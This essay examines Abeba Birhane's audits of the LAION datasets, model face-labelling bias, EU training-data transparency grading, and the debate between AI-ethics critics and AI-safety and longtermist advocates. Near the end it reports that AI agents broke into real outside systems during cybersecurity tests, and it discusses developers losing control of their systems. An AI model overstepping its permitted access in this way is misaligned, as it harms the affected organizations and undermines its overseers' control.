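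The rise is too large to be a sampling accident, but the dataset's size alone cannot have caused it. If LAION had drawn more captions at random from the same source and filtered them in the same way, the rate would have stayed about the same. One possible cause is that LAION lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) mention this in *Into the LAION's Den* and suggest that LAION may also have drawn on poorer parts of the web archive. The comparison supports a practical warning that anyone who wants much more web data may have to accept worse data, but it cannot establish a scaling law because the two datasets differ in several ways.

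Errors by the text classifier, pysentimiento, make the rates uncertain. A caption about telling a man to burn his trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, enough to fail. Since only about 3 captions in 1,000 failed, a classifier that wrongly flagged just 1 harmless caption in 1,000 would account for about a third of the failures. Such errors would affect both datasets, so they explain the increase only if the larger dataset has a larger share of harmless captions that the classifier wrongly flags. Birhane and colleagues ask others to repeat the test with different classifiers.

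They also checked LAION's filter, which rated images as safe or unsafe without using their captions. About 6 per cent of the captions on unsafe images scored above 0.5 for hate, compared with 0.24 per cent of those on safe images. Filtering by image therefore removes a lot of hateful text, but some of the worst captions they read accompanied inoffensive pictures. This is their most useful result for anyone building a dataset, since checking the text as well would clearly improve the filtering.

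### Faces and forced labels

The first of the 2023 papers also tested whether the larger dataset produced worse models. In the one large model design it examined, Black men's faces matched the word "criminal" five times as often after training on the larger dataset. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models from OpenCLIP, an open project that trains models like CLIP on LAION's data.

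The researchers used photographs of 597 people from the Chicago Face Dataset, who had consented, received payment and stated their own race and gender. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and had a neutral expression. For each face, the model divided its probability among eight labels: "human being", "animal", the names of three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The researchers added "human being" and took the other seven from OpenAI's own tests of CLIP.

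The model first computes the cosine similarity *c* between the face and each label, written as "a photo of a criminal" and so on. It then converts these scores into probabilities:

*p*ⱼ = exp(100*c*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(100*c*ₖ)

This step magnifies small differences. If "criminal" scores 0.25 and "human being" 0.22, "criminal" gets about 20 times (e³) the probability of "human being". The scores of the two astronaut captions also differ by 0.03.

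The effect of more data depended on the size of the model. In the large model, ViT-L-14, the share labelled "criminal" rose by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In a smaller one, ViT-B-32, it fell by 20 and 47 points. (The paper's abstract gives these changes as percentages, but the smaller model's underlying rates show that they are percentage points.) Another small model, ViT-B-16, labelled 89 per cent of Black men as criminals when trained on LAION-400M and 49 per cent when trained on the larger dataset. For White men, the rate fell from 63 to 27 per cent. This model's results support Birhane's concern about unequal treatment but not her claim about scale. More data made the label rarer for both groups, but Black men went from being 1.4 times as likely as White men to receive it to 1.8 times as likely.

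Much of the large model's increase for Black men was a switch from "suspicious person" to "criminal". This is a change for the worse, but the earlier label was already insulting. The large model also labelled 61 per cent of White faces as criminal, against 77 per cent of Black faces, which suggests that the test itself made that label more likely. People rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", and plain, front-facing portraits look rather like police photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, had warned that a developer can define any class and the model "will provide some result".

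Birhane and colleagues accept that different labels or wording could easily reverse their results. They reply that they followed the standard choices and still found serious bias, which is a fair warning to developers who do the same. But they also attribute the effect directly to dataset scaling, which their study can't establish because they could not control the batch size or the length of training. Several of the 14 models are also snapshots of a single training run, and only one large model had been trained on the bigger dataset. Mozilla Foundation's *New research scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024) states that larger datasets make models more likely to label people of colour as criminals, and its opening lines don't limit this claim to the large model design.

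*DataComp* (2023) reports a test similar to the one by Birhane's team, on models trained on other web data, in which the chance of a non-human label was at most 0.1 per cent for any group. Birhane's team also found such labels to be very rare, so the old scandal of software labelling Black people as apes did not recur in these tests. But Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that the larger a model's training dataset, the more closely its biased impressions of faces resembled those of people. This gives some independent support to the idea that models learn subtler prejudices from larger datasets.

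None of the 597 people lost a job or had an encounter with the police because of these labels. Establishing that kind of harm would require finding a product that uses such a model and tracing its effect on a person. Algorithmic bias can be an injustice, as Birhane argues, but a laboratory test score is at most a reason to investigate whether an injustice has occurred.

### LAION's withdrawal and re-release

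Some images harm the person shown just by being in a dataset. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that he had confirmed 1,008 links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, about one in every 5.8 million links. Birhane and her co-authors had warned in 2021 that LAION-400M contained illegal material.

LAION (2023) took its datasets offline the day the report appeared. It stressed that the datasets contained only links, not images, and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. Removing a link from a dataset does not change a model already trained on the image. The Stanford report also recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

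In August 2024, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. Child-protection organizations had supplied more than 16 million hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images and their web addresses. LAION compared these with hashes of its own entries, so nobody had to look at the pictures. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had identified. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

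LAION says the total refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links. LAION is right that 2,236 is an upper limit for known material, since many of the links were probably dead. But the search could not count new images, because fingerprints match only images already catalogued. LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, and that earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner. Its main defence is that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them, whereas OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed.

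Birhane and her co-authors largely agreed with that defence. They called open access essential to their work and praised LAION for letting outsiders see data that companies normally hide. Publishing data also exposes a developer to bad publicity that a competitor with equally bad but unpublished data may escape.

### Auditing what developers disclose

Leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can examine little more than what the developers choose or have to disclose. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began a year later. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google had described the data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 only very briefly, in far less detail than the EU's template requires.

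Two researchers at Birhane's AI Accountability Lab and a colleague from Mozilla developed a way to grade the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider clearly named its data sources. Each check receives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with more weight for important information, and the scores determine grades for transparency and usefulness.

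In January 2026, the researchers found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents from other providers. Apertus, an open Swiss family of models, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. When asked whether public data had been used in training, Microsoft had answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. But Microsoft had not labelled the document as its required summary, so the researchers may have graded something written for another purpose. One researcher scored each document and another then checked the scores with the first, so the results don't show how closely two people working separately would agree.

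Disclosure had improved by the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that Google, Anthropic and Mistral had put summaries on dedicated pages, though the Lab had trouble finding them. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists models whose summaries the Lab could not find, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these summaries may exist on pages the Lab missed, but if specialists cannot find them, they are of little use to artists who want to know whether a company trained on their work.

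Policy scholars argued in January 2026 that such rules may be symbolic. A law can require information that does not serve its aims, regulators can fail to enforce it, and developers can publish what it requires without changing how they work. The first objection applies even to a perfectly completed EU summary, since a provider could earn an A for clearly describing a dataset that is full of slurs. The summaries describe where data came from and how the provider removed illegal content, but they include no captions to count or images to search, so nobody could use one to repeat the LAION audits.

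There is a little evidence on whether the grades change what developers do. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four providers that had clearly published a summary, and had heard back only from the Apertus team when they wrote their paper. The team accepted the criticisms and said it would take them into account in its next summary. That would improve the summary's description of the data without improving the data itself.

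## Birhane's criticism of AI safety and longtermism, and the replies

Birhane also insists on evidence when she comments on where AI is heading. However, she has said little about existential risk, longtermism and alignment. Most of her remarks appear in articles, interviews and posts about other subjects, and it is easy to credit her with arguments that her allies made. Critics of AI safety commonly make four claims: talk of existential risk distracts from present harm, it serves AI companies, its scenarios are speculative, and the phrase "human values" obscures whose values count. Birhane has said something close to each, but usually about hype or corporate power in general.

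### What Birhane has said

In *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap* (2022), which *WIRED* published nine days after ChatGPT's release, Birhane and the computer scientist Deborah Raji criticized the excitement over large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. They called the hype about machine consciousness and artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work, "not much more than a distraction from the actual harm". They did not discuss human extinction, and the harms they described were failures in use. For example, after Google added a language model to its search engine, someone who asked how to handle a seizure received advice to hold the person down, which could be fatal.

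Two open letters brought the risk of extinction from AI into public debate in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the extinction risk should be a global priority. People other than Birhane made the best-known objections. Raji, for instance, said in June that a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from problems they could start solving.

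Birhane's profile in *TIME* that September was about her dataset audits, judging by the text in Fana's *Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane among the TIME100 Most Influential People* (2023). The same page describes an attack on the ideologies of people trying to build artificial general intelligence. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleague Émile Torres made that attack, which covers longtermism.

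In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, a 2025 post about that February's AI Action Summit in Paris, Birhane called slogans such as "benefiting humanity" a facade, because large companies had abandoned pledges on misinformation, diversity and weapons. Her most direct comment on an alignment method in these writings is in a footnote, where she wrote that models encode racism even after developers correct them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer.

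That July, she gave a keynote at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. Hours beforehand, the organizers told her to change her slides, as Goudarzi (2025) reported in *AI for good, with caveats*. Birhane removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, replaced "genocide" with "war crimes", and dropped a slide about Meta's use of illegally downloaded data. She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and showed company logos. In *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, Birhane (2025) counted 37 people from industry, five from academia and three from civil society among the 82 main-stage speakers.

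She also told Goudarzi that large, general-purpose AI "has to go", and that small models built for a specific purpose and run with communities might do some good. This implies that making a general-purpose system safe would not satisfy her, because she does not want companies to build it, though she did not draw that conclusion about alignment herself.

In *AI for Good*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, Birhane (2026) argued that hunger and unequal access to education need political decisions that no technology can replace. She would drop the phrase "AI for good" and have governments demand sound evidence of benefits before adopting AI systems. This is a sensible test, but she praises small community projects in the same interview without offering such evidence for them.

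### Whether existential risk distracts from present harm

The distraction claim is causal, so it needs evidence that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. Critics first say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and lets companies steer discussion towards the future. They then say that these effects draw attention away from present harm. The paper questions whether such talk causes these effects, since companies in many industries seek influence over their own regulation.

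The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were consistently more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

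This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. But the experiments measured reactions to headlines the researchers chose, so they could not show whether editors who run stories about extinction publish fewer about welfare algorithms, or whether ministers who spend time on one issue have less for the other.

A 2023 review also found little sign of distraction in policy, web searches, the online followings of AI-ethics advocates or the funding of groups working on current harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October, for example, dealt with discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. Such trends are weaker evidence than an experiment, because interest in every aspect of AI was growing after ChatGPT, and attention to current harms could have risen less than it would have without the warnings.

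*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) places part of the dispute in research agendas, which neither the experiments nor the review measured. AI-ethics researchers complain that the alignment camp has been better at recruiting students and getting sympathizers into influential positions, while some in that camp deny that it has more resources. Writing in a medical ethics journal, Jecker (2024) makes a similar complaint about diverted attention.

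In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics research. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central topic.

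The growth of safety research does not show that it displaced other research. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so a field could have lost half its share and still published more. The finding that no safety paper made race central partly reflects how papers were classified. Each paper went into one category, and research on discrimination counted as ethics, so a paper mainly about an AI system's racism would have been an ethics paper even if its authors considered racism a safety problem.

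A better sign of separation is that three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of the papers focused on race but only 2.5 per cent of all the papers. Evidence of distraction would have to show that researchers or funders turned from present harms to existential risk, and neither the surveys nor the paper counts show this.

### Whether the talk serves AI companies

Allied critics have made this claim more directly than Birhane. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares warnings of extinction to the hyperloop, an imagined transport system that it says Elon Musk promoted to obstruct a high-speed railway in California. It adds that American and European government documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that by September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of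 the European Commission, was using the language of existential risk. The change could be the result of successful lobbying or of officials reacting to much more capable systems.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane and six colleagues define corporate capture as a process by which regulation and public bodies come to serve companies rather than people. They drew 27 patterns of capture from academic literature and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

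They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", which mostly meant portraying regulation as red tape or an obstacle to innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. They also describe lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers, political donations, officials who own shares in companies they regulate, and former policymakers who take jobs in the industry.

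The study gives regulators a useful list of things to look for, but a matching pattern does not always mean that capture took place. For example, a company that says a rule will stifle innovation is trying to influence the government, which may ignore it, and a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily persuaded any public body to act on its behalf. The articles also come from moments when companies had the most reason to lobby, so the 249 cases found in 100 articles are not a measure of how common capture is at other times.

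The results do little to support the claim about existential risk. The British and South Korean summits were about AI safety, so if warnings of extinction were the industry's main tool, they should have been prominent in the coverage. Instead, the leading narratives that Birhane and her colleagues report are complaints about regulation. Warnings of extinction may still help large companies, for instance by justifying licences that small competitors could not afford. But a warning can be true and still benefit the person who gives it, so we cannot determine how large the risk is from the companies' motives alone.

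Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026) quotes co-author Roel Dobbe, who wants people to declare conflicts of interest when they take part in rule-making or publish research on the social effects of AI. Someone who fears human extinction from AI has as much reason as Birhane to want regulators who are independent of AI companies.

### How speculative the scenarios are

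Birhane comes closest to addressing speculation when she discusses a forecast about AI's abilities. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), which she wrote with Kris Shrishak, criticizes von der Leyen for repeating technology executives' claims about artificial general intelligence and "superintelligence". Von der Leyen had said in May 2025 that AI was likely to approach human reasoning the following year. More than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the remark, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, and the number of signatories later passed 200. They wrote that she had relied on executives' promotional claims, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*.

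AI systems improved rapidly in 2026, especially in mathematics and software, so the forecast looks much better now than it did to the signatories. They were still right that a government planning its budget should look for evidence from people who do not profit from the answer, even if those who do turn out to be correct.

A system can reason as well as a person without being dangerous, so the claim that AI could cause human extinction needs a separate argument. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely because the scenario depends on doubtful assumptions about intelligence and technology, and because physical limits would constrain even a superintelligent system. In August and September 2026, however, the independent evaluator METR and the AI company Anthropic reported that AI agents had broken into real outside systems during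 cybersecurity tests.

These incidents are weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction, since getting into a company's network is far short of killing everyone. They are much stronger evidence that developers can lose control of what their systems do. They also fit badly into a division between speculative future risks and real present ones, because the agents entered the systems of real organizations.

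### Whose values alignment serves

Birhane has not set out a full argument about values in alignment, but her other work suggests one. In the 2022 study of machine-learning papers, she and her colleagues argued that researchers present their own choices as neutral and define success in ways that favour the powerful. The phrase "human values" could hide a similar choice, because people disagree about values and a developer has to decide whose preferences to train on.

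RLHF shows how this can happen. Developers commonly assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between two scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A, and the other 30 per cent prefer B because A insults their religion. The formula then gives A a score about 0.85 higher than B. A model that only maximizes the score will answer A every time, so the minority never gets the answer it prefers, instead of getting it 30 per cent of the time. In practice, developers limit how far training can change the model, which reduces the effect. They could also give the minority's objection more weight, but they cannot determine from the ratings whether they should.

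*Value Imprint* (2024), by Ike Obi and colleagues, examined the human values in such training data. The researchers developed a taxonomy of values from philosophy and ethics, labelled 6,501 preferences by hand, and used the labels to train a classifier. They applied the classifier to three datasets, including one published by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. Values related to information, such as knowledge and information seeking, were the most common in all three. Well-being, justice, and human and animal rights were among the least common.

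These results resemble those of the 2022 study, which found no mention of justice in 100 influential papers. But people mostly ask chatbots for information, and a good answer about how to repair a bicycle doesn't need to mention justice. The audit shows which values appear in the data, but to answer Birhane's question of whose values they are, researchers would also need to know who the raters were, what instructions they received and whether different groups of raters disagreed.

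Alignment researchers have a good reply to part of this criticism. If a medical chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in a particular dialect, it fails to do what those users want, so this kind of bias is an alignment failure that researchers can measure and train against. Birhane warns in a footnote that such training leaves a lot of racism in place, and that better outputs may hide harm elsewhere. The remaining racism is a reason to improve the methods, and the possible hidden harm is a reason to study what happens to the people who use the system.

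The reply is weaker when a system serves one person at another's expense. An accurate lending algorithm that deepens racial inequality is still aligned with the bank that uses it. Developers' safety rules rarely address this kind of harm. As Silva notes, most of their frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous have no threshold for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

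Birhane faces a similar difficulty and accepts, in her post on the Paris summit, that agreement on what the public wants may be impossible. She proposes giving people more power over AI through independent audits, unions, legal action and local projects. These would let more people contest a developer's choice of values but, like her relational ethics, they don't settle whose values should prevail.

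### Extinction and the people harmed first

One reply to Birhane's side is that extinction would also kill the people she wants to protect. When asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered that other issues would no longer matter once everyone was extinct. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said that machines much smarter than people are a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva quotes both men to illustrate a habit of ranking racism too low.

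The reply does not depend on longtermism. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a thousand would save eight million lives on average, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. If it lowered the chance by only one in a billion, the average would be eight lives, and the money might do more good if spent on fixing a welfare office's faulty software. The reply therefore needs a credible estimate of how much a policy would reduce the risk, and nobody has a reliable way to produce one.

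Longtermists count the future generations who would never exist among the losses from human extinction, which makes even tiny reductions in the risk of extinction look valuable. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century. Doubts about the arguments for that risk would therefore weaken the practical case for longtermism and make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

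Birhane's relational ethics suggests another objection. People who do not yet exist cannot describe their circumstances or contest decisions made in their name, so a few experts end up speaking for them. This is an inference from her work, and the objection does not apply to concern for people already alive. Tegmark's reply shows that marginalized people share the danger, but it does not address whether they have a say in how to respond or in who bears the burden.

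Several writers take both kinds of risk seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that regulation must address both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, defend discussing both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing systems can worsen other existential risks. Disinformation, for example, might weaken a government's response to a pandemic. In such cases, work on present harm also reduces existential risk, though the paper leaves the size of the effect to later research.

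Some people in the two camps have also shared a funder or worked together. One author of the 2022 values paper held an Open Phil AI Fellowship, and the foundation behind it was also a major funder of research on existential risk from AI. In September 2025, Birhane joined Hinton, Tegmark and other AI researchers at a Vatican meeting on AI, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025). *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* lists all three among the drafters of the group's declaration.

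The declaration, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, lists risks including job displacement, mass surveillance, disinformation and environmental damage, citing an international scientific report on AI safety. Birhane called the declaration an important step, and said that a better future also required confronting the use of AI by large companies and governments "to power genocide and enable mass surveillance".
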